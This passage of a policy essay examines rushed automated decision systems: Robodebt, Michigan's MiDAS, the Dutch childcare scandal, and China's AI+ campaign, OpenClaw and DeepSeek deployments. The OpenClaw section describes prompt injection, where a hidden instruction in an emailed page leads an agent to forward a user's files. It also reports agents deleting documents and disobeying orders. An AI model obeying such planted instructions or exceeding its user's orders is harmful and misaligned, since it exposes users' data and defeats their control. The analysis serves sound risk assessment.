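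*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, by Garbutt-Young, reports that about 125,000 people had registered. That is fewer than a third of the number the government had pursued. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, which the first settlement had not required. The Federal Court of Australia expects the last payments in July 2028.

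### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It had hired the software company in 2011, so the evidence of a rush is weaker than in Australia. The agency did want the software to decide as much as possible. A consulting firm had advised that an examiner should review the decisions MiDAS recommended, and the agency let it decide many cases alone. (The same consultants had also urged the agency to cure its staff of their reluctance to find fraud.)

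The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in its 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage reports did not match a person's claim, MiDAS issued a questionnaire. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same when a claimant ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also stated that any mistake was unintentional. The software could not assess intent, even though the accusation depended on it. It then issued a demand for money and, if the person did not pay, started seizing tax refunds.

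Penalties were up to four times the disputed amount. After Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

MiDAS also used a form of income averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them across the weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked in both months. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

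Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they have different denominators. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) credits the state auditor with a figure of 92 per cent, which seems to describe only cases that people appealed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 93 per cent, from a review of some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. The final count, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers every fraud penalty from the period that nobody had appealed:

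| How the agency reached its original finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Across the batches, the agency reversed about 70 per cent of its fraud determinations. It maintained that most of these people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in an earlier batch, where staff had played some part, to quarterly averaging. The agency dropped those cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, so a reversal sometimes meant that the state could not prove its accusation, rather than that the claimant had proved innocence. Since the state should have had proof before it accused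 anyone, I would not call the 85 per cent figure an exaggeration.

The agency withdrew almost half of its findings even when an investigator had been involved, as the second row of the table shows. This rate was far lower than for findings made without an investigator, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Staff could use the same decision rules as the software, and a reviewer who applies the rule "no reply means fraud" will repeat the software's mistake.

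Phoning a hundred people who had not answered would have been a good test. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, had moved, and the agency kept writing to her old address. In the early 2017 batch, 15 per cent of reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

Appealing did not always stop the agency from collecting. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014, and he protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, then declared its own findings void that September.

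Claimants, their lawyers and local journalists drew attention to the false accusations. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes a year of the station's reports on them and a later audit that found the state unemployment agency needed to explain its accusations better. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called for a review of every automated case.

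The agency had switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. The review took until August 2017 and led to more than $20.8 million in refunds, and the state passed a law against fraud findings based only on computer-identified mismatches. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that about 3,000 people share the settlement.

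Individual officials fared better. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, as published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors because no earlier case had clearly established that the forms violated the constitution. The court did not decide whether they did.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority settles the exact amount afterwards. In 2013, news that a Bulgarian gang had been collecting Dutch benefits led politicians to demand a crackdown. The tax authority began using a risk-scoring model for childcare claims around the same time.

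The Dutch tax authority trained its model on past benefit applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and used it to score new ones. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications without seeing why they had scored high. From 2016 to 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality.

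The model influenced whom officials investigated, but it did not decide who had committed fraud or how much they had to repay. Many families came under suspicion not because of the model but because a fraud team was investigating all the customers of certain childcare agencies. Officials stopped payments and left parents to prove that their claims were right. They also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove payment of the last €300 of their own share of the fees might have to repay all of it. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also refused many parents a normal repayment plan on the ground that the parents had acted with intent or gross negligence.

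Two tests were therefore missing. The tax authority could have checked the model by mixing randomly chosen applications with the high-scoring ones, without telling officials which were which, and comparing the errors they found among Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. That would not have shown the harm caused by the repayment rule, which would have ruined families even if the model had chosen them perfectly. Finding that harm required working out what the rule did to a household that had made a small mistake.

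Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, began challenging the authority in 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct, and one of the authority's own legal advisers wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on it. Members of parliament and journalists kept pressing for documents, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and also blamed parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month. It offered each affected parent at least €30,000, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as affected.

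### What carries over to language models

These systems were much simpler than a language model. The Michigan court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the Royal Commission described Robodebt's software as "extremely rigid" (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). A language model might have done some of the work better, because it could read a payslip or a letter about a lost job and ask a sensible follow-up question instead of offering boxes to tick, as MiDAS did.

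But better software would still have caused much of the harm. Even if a more capable model had applied income averaging flawlessly, the debts would have been unlawful. An agency that uses an AI agent to write to claimants and close their files must also decide what happens when nobody answers. If not replying counts against claimants, people who have moved or fallen ill will lose money however well the agent writes.

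According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a "key factor in the harm". The Michigan figures suggest that adding human review back is not enough unless the reviewer can examine new evidence and has the authority to disagree. Dutch officials saw a score with no reasons. A language model can supply well-written reasons, but that may be worse than giving none if they persuade a busy official and did not produce the recommendation.

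The older cases help least with testing language models. A fixed rule makes the same mistake whenever it is applied to the same facts, so one worked example is enough to show that income averaging is unsound. A language model may handle one file correctly and invent a fact in the next, so testers have to estimate how often it fails. If it gets one file in 200 wrong, a test on 100 files has about a 61 per cent chance of finding no errors. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 letters a week, the same model would produce about 100 wrong letters a week.

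Outside scrutiny would also have to change if agencies used language models. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. An expert can see what is wrong with an averaging rule by reading it, but a language model's instructions, or even its parameters, reveal far less about how it will treat a particular claimant. Auditors would therefore need access to the running system and a sample of real cases.

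Errors made by a language model would also be harder to correct. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt calculated that way and refund the money. A language model's errors have no shared feature to search for, so an agency would have to reopen the files one at a time to find the people affected. It could do this only if it had kept the documents, instructions and output for each decision.

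## China's AI+ initiative

The Chinese government's AI+ initiative of August 2025 sets deadlines for bringing AI into ordinary use across almost the whole economy. The name means AI plus a sector, as in "AI + manufacturing", and copies Internet+, a 2015 campaign that helped bring Chinese businesses online.

The Australian, Dutch and Michigan welfare systems each belonged to one agency, which could have tested its own software. AI+ has no single system to test, because the central government announces goals and thousands of local governments, state companies and private firms decide what to install. If the campaign weakens safety checks, it will mostly do so locally, where national investigators are unlikely to look.

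### The State Council's Opinions

The initiative's governing document is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. It is an "opinion", a type of document that contains instructions for lower levels of government but is not a law. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, governance and global cooperation. The proposals range from farm drones and virtual teachers to AI that handles government paperwork from start to finish.

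The targets of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030 apply to the "penetration rate" of both AI agents and new smart terminals, which are devices such as connected cars, AI phones, robots and wearables. The goal for 2035 is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", with no number attached.

A penetration rate is the share of a group of people, firms or devices that uses a technology, but the Opinions don't specify which group. Matt Sheehan writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that he asked several people, some of them Chinese and trained in law or policy, whether the rates cover the six fields or the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most said the text was unclear. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* interprets the 70 per cent as adoption of agents across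 the major industries, which is one possible reading.

Chinese planners do sometimes define such rates. *关键任务指标* ("Key task indicators"), a table of 5G targets on the website of China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), sets a 45 per cent penetration rate for 5G in industry. A note defines this as the share of large and medium-sized industrial firms that use 5G in their operations. Officials can use that definition to check whether the target has been met, but it is hard to see how they could check the AI+ target.

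The State Council names opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms as risks. It calls for advance assessment, monitoring, emergency response and stricter management of riskier uses. It also wants progress on AI legislation and improvements to the existing system under which companies file their models with regulators and undergo security assessments. It wants government offices to adopt AI in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". These aims are sensible, but none has a numerical target or a deadline, and the Opinions do not specify a test that a system must pass before a hospital or benefits office relies on it.

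The State Council also wants better rules on "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" for people who try out AI. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the document gives officials some political cover to experiment. That could help safety if it lets a mayor admit that a pilot failed, but it could also make the mayor more willing to launch one without checking it.

Foreign rivalry is part of the motive, though it is hard to say how large a part. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, observes that Beijing presents AI both as a global public good and as the ultimate weapon in international competition. But she also lists domestic problems that the leadership expects AI to solve, including an ageing population and weak consumption. The Opinions name no rival country. The English translation says China will "take the lead" in integrating AI with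 the six fields, but the Chinese phrase can also mean that these fields will come first. China would have had reasons to write most of this document even without a foreign competitor.

### From signal to campaign

China often carries out such policies through campaign-style implementation, a burst of political mobilisation in which officials at every level compete to show results. Sheehan describes this as "call-and-response", in which the leadership issues a call and ministries, mayors, companies and universities respond as they see fit.

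The central government first signals to officials that the leadership cares about AI and that doing almost anything to advance it will improve their appraisals and speed their promotion. The vagueness of the targets therefore matters less to them than it would to an auditor. Arcesati likewise thinks the percentages show officials and firms where to direct their efforts, and that nobody will measure them against these figures.

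Provinces then write their own plans. After the 2017 national AI plan, more than 20 provinces issued at least 30 policies by the end of 2018, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counted more than 1,400 uses of the term "artificial intelligence" in the provinces' outlines for the five years to 2030. Despite the headline, the outlines have a lot in common. Eighteen provinces made arrangements under the same six fields as the State Council, 23 plan to expand or improve their computing infrastructure, and 27 plan to build high-quality datasets. (Ningxia's will cover the wine industry, which is at least distinctive.)

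China has set up more than 30 national pilot bases for applying AI, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). One in Jinan, for industrial software, is to produce 20 demonstration projects for others to copy. Cities also advertise for ideas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a list from Xiamen of over 100 possible uses of AI in city and district government, with contact details for each, presumably so that companies can pitch products. Most of the uses are mundane, such as catching mistakes in paperwork, but some districts want AI for surveillance.

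Superiors then judge officials on visible results, such as a launch event or a count of installed agents, which fit easily into an annual report. Finding out whether the software makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did takes much longer, and the answer may be embarrassing. Copying a neighbouring city is therefore the safe choice for a cautious official, since it is quick and few people get into trouble for doing what everyone else did. The central government usually intervenes once the copies have become expensive.

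The steps overlap in practice. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, points out that almost a decade of local experiments preceded the national AI+ policy, so the central government was partly adopting what some localities were already doing.

The method has worked fairly well before. Sheehan, who closely watched the Internet+ campaign and the 2017 AI plan, believes that both sped up their industries, although many projects were wasteful. Scott Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, describes the same approach, in which many initiatives fail, some succeed and the economy grows. But this works only if failures do little harm. When a food delivery app fails, investors lose money and customers order from another one. Singer notes that a hospital needs months or years of development to fit AI to its medical work, regulations and existing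 systems. If a hospital skips that work to meet a deadline and the AI fails, much of the harm falls on patients.

### The manufacturing plan

The signal soon reached individual industries. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the industry ministry issued with seven other bodies, turns the State Council's ambition into a list of things to produce by 2027:

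| Goal for 2027 | Number |
|---|---|
| General-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 |
| "High-level" industrial AI agents | 1,000 |
| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 |
| Typical uses to spread across industry | 500 |
| Benchmark companies for others to follow | 1,000 |
| Companies with global influence that dominate their field | 2 to 3 |

The ministries' plan encourages local governments to give firms "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of running AI. Large state companies are to adopt AI first and open their factories for trials. Teams of experts will tour industrial parks to match suppliers with customers.

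These goals are clearer than the 70 per cent target, but they all count output. An agent that predicts when a cement kiln needs maintenance counts the same whether it is right 60 or 99 per cent of the time. The ministries do promise measures for monitoring and evaluating AI use, which could eventually correct this.

Some of the proposed uses would make factories safer. The plan suggests using AI to monitor chemical plants and to spot dangerous conduct on food production lines. But a plant that relies on an AI monitor and cuts human inspections could miss leaks that the monitor fails to detect. The plan's security section calls for protection against data theft and tampering, and for fewer hallucinations. Officials still have to "research and formulate" standards for evaluating AI in industry, grading its risks and handling emergencies. The plan is more specific about driverless vehicles,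 calling for testing and safety assessments alongside pilot programmes for letting them onto the market and the roads. It sets a deadline for factory agents, but there is no equivalent test for them yet.

The government has similar plans for other sectors. The planning agency and the National Energy Administration issued an energy plan within weeks of the Opinions. Sheehan counted 33 mentions of data in it, mostly because better sharing of energy data is central to the plan. In education, the State Council wants AI used in every part of teaching, including as "smart learning partners", and hopes this will shift schools from passing on knowledge to developing abilities. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reports that the industry ministry added a plan for the software industry in September 2026, with a first set of goals for 2028.

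### Fear of waste and fear of unsafe systems

President Xi Jinping had criticised local enthusiasm for AI a month before the Opinions appeared. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* reports that he complained at a July 2025 meeting on urban development that new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?"

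The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that coordinates AI+, held a briefing on 29 August 2025, three days after the State Council published its targets. NDRC official Zhang Kailin said the government would avoid "disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach", Fortune reported. The agency also promised to keep issuing vouchers that subsidise companies' computing, according to Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI*. A provincial official could reasonably have taken this as an instruction to move quickly without copying other provinces.

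Both warnings were about money. Chinese carmakers were using less than half of their electric-vehicle production capacity, prices were falling, and many local governments were deep in debt. Officials feared that the same would happen with AI. Daniel Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, found the same concern among Chinese experts. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that provinces did not need to duplicate one another's projects and warned of overcapacity and bad debts. The party secretary of Guangxi, a province of little importance to Chinese AI, had declared that Guangxi "cannot be absent" from the field.

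Fu also quotes people who worry about the systems themselves. In April 2025 the chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, said that large models still had a long way to go before they could serve as production tools. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company, warned of data breaches and deepfake scams, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao spoke of "existential risks". The chief engineer's judgement may be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since then. The security problems have become more pressing as agents gain access to people's files and accounts.

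Eliminating waste would do little for safety. Provinces could cancel unnecessary data centres while clinics continued to use diagnostic tools that nobody had checked. Duplication could even be useful, because a fault that one city misses might show up when others try the same system. But that would require cities to publish their failures, and officials whose careers depend on visible success have little reason to do so.

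The two fears also lead to different views of what counts as failure. In an article for Carnegie, Singer predicts that AI+ will fall short because money is scarce and AI is hard to fit into existing work. In a later piece, *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer considers the opposite case, in which AI spreads so fast that the state can't manage the resulting unemployment and other social disruption. The risk of accidents rises if the campaign works, because more people then rely on the software. A campaign that is mostly for show wastes money but may hurt few people.

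### OpenClaw

In March 2026, public efforts to promote and restrain AI in China both centered on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a messaging app to do tasks such as booking flights and sorting email. By mid-March, China had about 85,000 active copies and the United States had 48,900, according to a security company's figures cited in CFR's *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. Hundreds of people queued outside the headquarters of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, to have engineers install OpenClaw.

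An agent like this is risky because it can read private data, receive material from strangers and send messages. Suppose an attacker emails the user a page containing a hidden instruction to forward the contents of a folder. When the agent reads the page to summarise it, it may follow the instruction as if the user had given it. This is called prompt injection. Caixin's *China Cyber Agency Warns of Risks in OpenClaw AI* (2026) lists it, along with malicious plug-ins and operating errors, among the problems that China's national cyber emergency team had already seen.

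Several separate accounts confirm that local governments promoted OpenClaw. *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*, a Reuters report by Eduardo Baptista from 9 March, describes draft measures from Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, and from high-tech zones in Wuxi and Hefei, all presented as part of AI+. Longgang and Hefei each proposed up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in subsidies and financing for companies that build notable OpenClaw applications. *China's OpenClaw push* (Yuqi Cheng, 2026), written for the consultancy Sinolytics, counted six districts with nearly identical packages within a week. These were drafts, and it is not clear how much the districts later paid.

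The restrictions are equally well documented, except for the notices to state bodies, which rest on anonymous sources. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, were warned not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some banned it and others required approval.

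| Date in 2026 | Promotion | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Longgang publishes draft subsidies | |
| 10 March | | Cyber emergency team issues a risk alert |
| By 11 March | | State agencies and banks receive notices |
| 14 March | Longgang hosts an OpenClaw conference with free installation | |
| 22 March | | Official safety guidelines for users, companies and cloud providers |
| 31 March | | Draft national guidelines on the security of such agents go out for comment |
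| 8 May | National policy on AI agents encourages their use across many sectors | The same policy asks for testing, filing and recalls in sensitive sectors |

China Daily (2026) reported that the emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile". The team also said that improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*). Users who called themselves "lobster victims", after the software's logo, complained that their agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders. These reports show that harm occurred, but not how often or how severe it was.

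Longgang held its conference four days after the alert. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports that engineers from the AI company Moonshot installed the software for free. The district also offered companies subsidies of up to 2 million yuan a year to buy or build agents based on OpenClaw. An official in another eastern province told Nikkei that many of these moves were "simply following the trend". She added that officials had to keep talking about AI or they might "appear to lag behind". Her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups, and a year earlier the city had promoted the DeepSeek models just as hard.

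She was afraid of falling behind other Chinese officials, not the United States. The districts wanted start-ups, jobs and a good report to their superiors. Their position resembles that of the two states in the earlier illustration. A district that offers subsidies first may attract the companies, while users and firms elsewhere suffer much of the damage from a leaky agent. Competition inside China explains the rush that followed Beijing's signal, though foreign rivalry may help explain why Beijing sent it.

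Some districts considered security. Wuxi's draft, for example, required cloud platforms that provide OpenClaw to block its access to sensitive data. Tencent, Moonshot and others released versions that use Chinese models and keep data on domestic servers or the user's own machine, which Nikkei thought should meet many of Beijing's concerns. These changes would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder or obeying a hidden instruction.

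The public record shows that subsidies came before the guidelines, the draft security standards and the national policy. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which translates the May policy, sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Unlike the Australian files, the record does not show an official setting aside a test that the district normally ran.

### How quickly the centre corrects mistakes

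The May policy is the most substantial correction so far. Three national agencies wrote it, and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) describes it as a step towards the AI+ goals. The policy separates decisions that only the user may make from those an agent may make with permission and those it may make by itself. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents are allowed and can require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, companies will mostly assess themselves.

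The American Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) counts China's coordinated regulators among its advantages in deploying AI, and the timing of China's response partly supports this. The emergency team issued its alert within days of the first local subsidies, and a national policy followed two months later. Australia, by contrast, took five years to stop averaging incomes after its lawyers first raised doubts. China's government can tell every state bank to check its computers in the same week, which is useful and may well be necessary with so many untested agents in use.

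But OpenClaw was an easy case for the security agencies because the software came from abroad, any security researcher could see its weaknesses, and no minister had staked a reputation on it. Even so, the agencies did not stop its local promotion, and much of their guidance to private users was not binding. Robodebt lasted because the department running it had every reason to defend it. A closer comparison to Robodebt would be a system that Beijing itself had promoted and that made mistakes that were hard to notice, such as underpaying pensions in one province. A vulnerability database would not pick up those mistakes, and they would have to be reported by officials whose appraisals depend on the system's success.

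China has been slower to correct waste. Local governments spent years racing to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without considering whether the local grid could supply them. The plan for 2026 to 2030 moves to restrain these governments, according to a contribution to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. Xi's complaint and the NDRC's warning date from the summer of 2025, but People's Daily carried almost the same warning about "blind expansion" in July 2026.

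The targets help to explain this. Cheng argues that high-tech zones used to compete for firms and employees and now compete over how many agents they run and how much computing those agents consume. An agent that has to redo bad work consumes more computing than one that gets it right the first time, so the worse agent scores higher on this measure. The leadership recognises that the wrong measures cause trouble. In *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets*, Frank Chen (2026) reports a five-month campaign to change how officials are judged, directed at debt, fraud and vanity projects. That could discourage showpieces, but to make AI safer, appraisals would also have to give credit to officials who delay a launch because a test went badly.

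### Progress towards 2027

In late 2026 the government reported rapid progress. The NDRC said AI's overall penetration rate in "key industries" had passed 80 per cent. People's Daily's *人工智能赋能千行百业（开局之年看规划落实进度条）* (8 December 2026) adds that 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicines, had set up more than 1,000 uses of AI. It also says that over 700 million people, more than half the population, were using generative AI, up from 602 million at the end of 2025. China had more than 56,000 "smart factories", according to an NDRC briefing reported in CCTV News' *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026).

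China's 70 per cent target covers smart terminals and agents, while the 80 per cent figure covers AI of any kind in selected industries, so the figure does not show that China has met its target a year early. If a factory counts as an AI user because it has one camera that checks for defects, an industry could reach 80 per cent without using any agents. The number of people who use generative AI does not show whether the target has been met either, since most of them may only be asking a chatbot questions. Based on these figures, China could be ahead of its target for 2027 or far behind it.

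The most pessimistic forecasts from 2025 now look less convincing. Sheehan and Singer both expected a lack of private investment to hold AI+ back. By March 2026, shares in the Chinese model developer MiniMax had risen nearly 640 per cent in the two months since its listing, so investors were no longer avoiding the industry. Their other objection, that fitting AI into existing organisations is slow and difficult, still stands, because investment in model developers does not train the staff of organisations such as hospitals to use AI.

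The government's current priorities are more cautious than its percentage targets. The NDRC says it will favour mining, work at heights and disaster response, where machines can take over dangerous jobs. At one lithium mine in the Kunlun mountains, more than 50 driverless trucks already haul ore while a supervisor monitors them from a control room. Zhu Keli, a Chinese economist quoted by Xinhua, expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first because the benefits are easy to measure. He thinks education, healthcare and public administration should proceed steadily and avoid adopting AI just because others are doing so. Local officials have this advice and the October 2025 guidelines for public bodies that use large models, but they also have a 70 per cent target that does not distinguish between sectors such as mining and education.

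## DeepSeek in Chinese public bodies and the bans abroad

Chinese cities began putting a large language model into public services more than six months before the State Council set its AI+ targets. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. It was open-weight, so any city with enough computing power could download it for free and run it on its own servers. Within about three weeks, some local governments in China had done so, while several foreign governments had barred DeepSeek from official devices.

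### From eight cities to 72 governments

Longgang, the Shenzhen district that promoted OpenClaw a year later, was one of the first local governments to adopt DeepSeek. It connected R1 to its systems in early February for more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025). China Daily's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025) reported that at least eight cities had announced something similar by 17 February. Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank, counted 72 provincial and city governments by early March, according to Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025). Zhiding treated all 72 as full deployments, but it probably relied on the governments' own announcements, since it could hardly have inspected that many in a few weeks.

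City leaders pressed for speed. An Wei, the Communist Party secretary of Zhengzhou, told officials to master models like DeepSeek and use them in making decisions. Senior figures in several other cities gave similar instructions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that national leaders, newly confident after R1, also encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure.

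Foreign rivalry was in the background, since a Chinese model that had startled Silicon Valley was a politically safe choice for a mayor. But the officials in Zhengzhou were answering to their party secretary. China Daily wrote that local governments were "racing" to embrace the technology, and they were competing with other Chinese cities.

### What the systems did

Most of the early systems answered questions or handled paperwork. A city typically puts R1 on its internal network and links it to a store of local documents. When a resident asks about a housing subsidy, the software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model, which writes a reply. This makes hallucinations less likely, but the reply will still be wrong if the search turns up an expired rule or the model misreads a current one.

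Telephone hotlines for complaints and enquiries were a common starting point, and Guangzhou, Hohhot, Meizhou and Guiyang all used DeepSeek on theirs. In Beijing, an assistant launched on 4 March helps businesses register and fill in forms at any hour. Wuxi gave community workers a tool that advises on mediation, the protection of minors and domestic violence. Futian, another Shenzhen district, introduced 70 "AI employees" for 240 kinds of task, many of them in document processing. The riskiest use was in Guiyang, where the emergency dispatch system can recommend first aid. A city official there said DeepSeek could help save lives.

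The cities published some impressive figures, though few of them can bear much weight:

| City or district | Reported result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Hotline waits down 43%; 97% of calls sent to the right place | The upgrade also included other new technology |
| Meizhou | Hotline waits down from 32 to 23 seconds; calls resolved in 194 seconds instead of 254 | Published the day after the official launch |
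| Futian | 95% accuracy in document formatting; review time down 90% | Measures layout, not whether the content is right |
| Futian | Accuracy in handling public requests up from 70% to 95% | No account of who judged the requests |

The Meizhou figures come from Global Times' *Local governments, hospitals in China embrace DeepSeek* (2025). The hotline officially adopted DeepSeek on a Friday, and the city's website announced the improvement the next day. Either the city had run an earlier trial that it did not describe, or it was reporting one day of calls. Shorter calls are also ambiguous, because callers who get a confident wrong answer hang up sooner too.

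There is a little direct evidence of use. A civil servant in Hebei province told Global Times that she and her colleagues draft official documents with DeepSeek, which leaves them more time for policy design. Shenzhen Daily reported that a system in Linyi that builds credit profiles of companies had covered more than 14,000 firms and helped with loan approvals worth 3.66 billion yuan (about $510 million). A wrong profile could prevent a firm from getting a loan, but the newspaper does not distinguish DeepSeek's role from that of the rest of the software. Other evidence consists only of plans, such as Xiamen's list of proposed uses, a few of which name DeepSeek, according to CSET.

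Shenzhen assured residents that it had tested the model rigorously and that staff would remain available around the clock. Residents would have learned more from the test questions and the model's error rate. If Guiyang had recordings of old emergency calls, it could have tested the model cheaply by replaying a few hundred of them and asking paramedics to grade the first-aid advice.

By late March, Thome had found no widespread reports of failures in these services. That is mildly reassuring, but most of the systems were only weeks old, and a person who receives bad advice about a subsidy may never learn that it was wrong.

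### DeepSeek in the top hospitals

The evidence on hospitals is better. For their review *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals in May and June 2025 and recorded what each had disclosed about DeepSeek, including any testing or risks. They compared these disclosures with 27 published studies of DeepSeek's performance on clinical cases.

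They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. The first was on 10 February, three weeks after R1's release, and 37 of the 58 came within a month of it. Hospitals could have used the model only for clerical work, which would have worried the researchers less. Instead, 35 of the deployments were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medication. Another 29 helped to write clinical records and 28 to arrange appointments. (Many did several of these things.)

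Hospitals had disclosed a pre-launch assessment for only 21 of the 58 deployments, and results for 13. None described the test cases or the scoring method. For five deployments, the hospital mentioned possible risks and what it was doing about them.

| | Hospitals' disclosures | Published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in diagnosis | 90–100% | 62–92.5% |
| Accuracy in recommending treatment | 85–95% | 63.9–87% |
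| Mentioned inappropriate recommendations | 1 of 58 | 13 of 27 |
| Mentioned hallucination | 5 of 58 | 2 of 27 |

The accuracy figures can't be compared fairly because the hospitals and the researchers set different tasks. The hospitals' 100 per cent, for instance, was for pathology slides with no disease on them. If the test contained only such slides, a program that called every slide healthy would also have scored 100 per cent. The third row gives a more informative contrast. Nearly half of the studies mentioned the risk of inappropriate recommendations, compared with one in 58 hospital deployments, although recommending treatment was among the most common uses. However, hospitals mentioned hallucination slightly more often than the researchers did.

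The studies were also too late and too small to have guided the hospitals. The first appeared on 28 February, when the rush was well under way, and only two came out before April. None examined a system installed in any of these hospitals. Most used simulated patients, and the median study had 21 cases. A model that gets 19 of 21 cases right scores 90 per cent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 70 to 99 per cent.

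Jiang and colleagues concede that hospitals may have tested DeepSeek thoroughly without reporting it, and that installing a model does not prove that doctors use it. They still believe that most hospitals skipped a comprehensive assessment, because they deployed the model so soon after its release. This inference is reasonable, since a hospital can install a downloaded model in days, while a trial that follows patients long enough to see whether they were treated correctly takes months. The review documents no injuries to patients.

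The researchers explain the hospitals' decisions by pointing to a free and capable model, social media, and fear of looking technologically backward. They say global competition over AI could make selective reporting worse, but they do not show that it drove those decisions. They also describe a gap in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which place most duties on the companies that supply a model and relatively few on a hospital that downloads one and connects it to patients' records.

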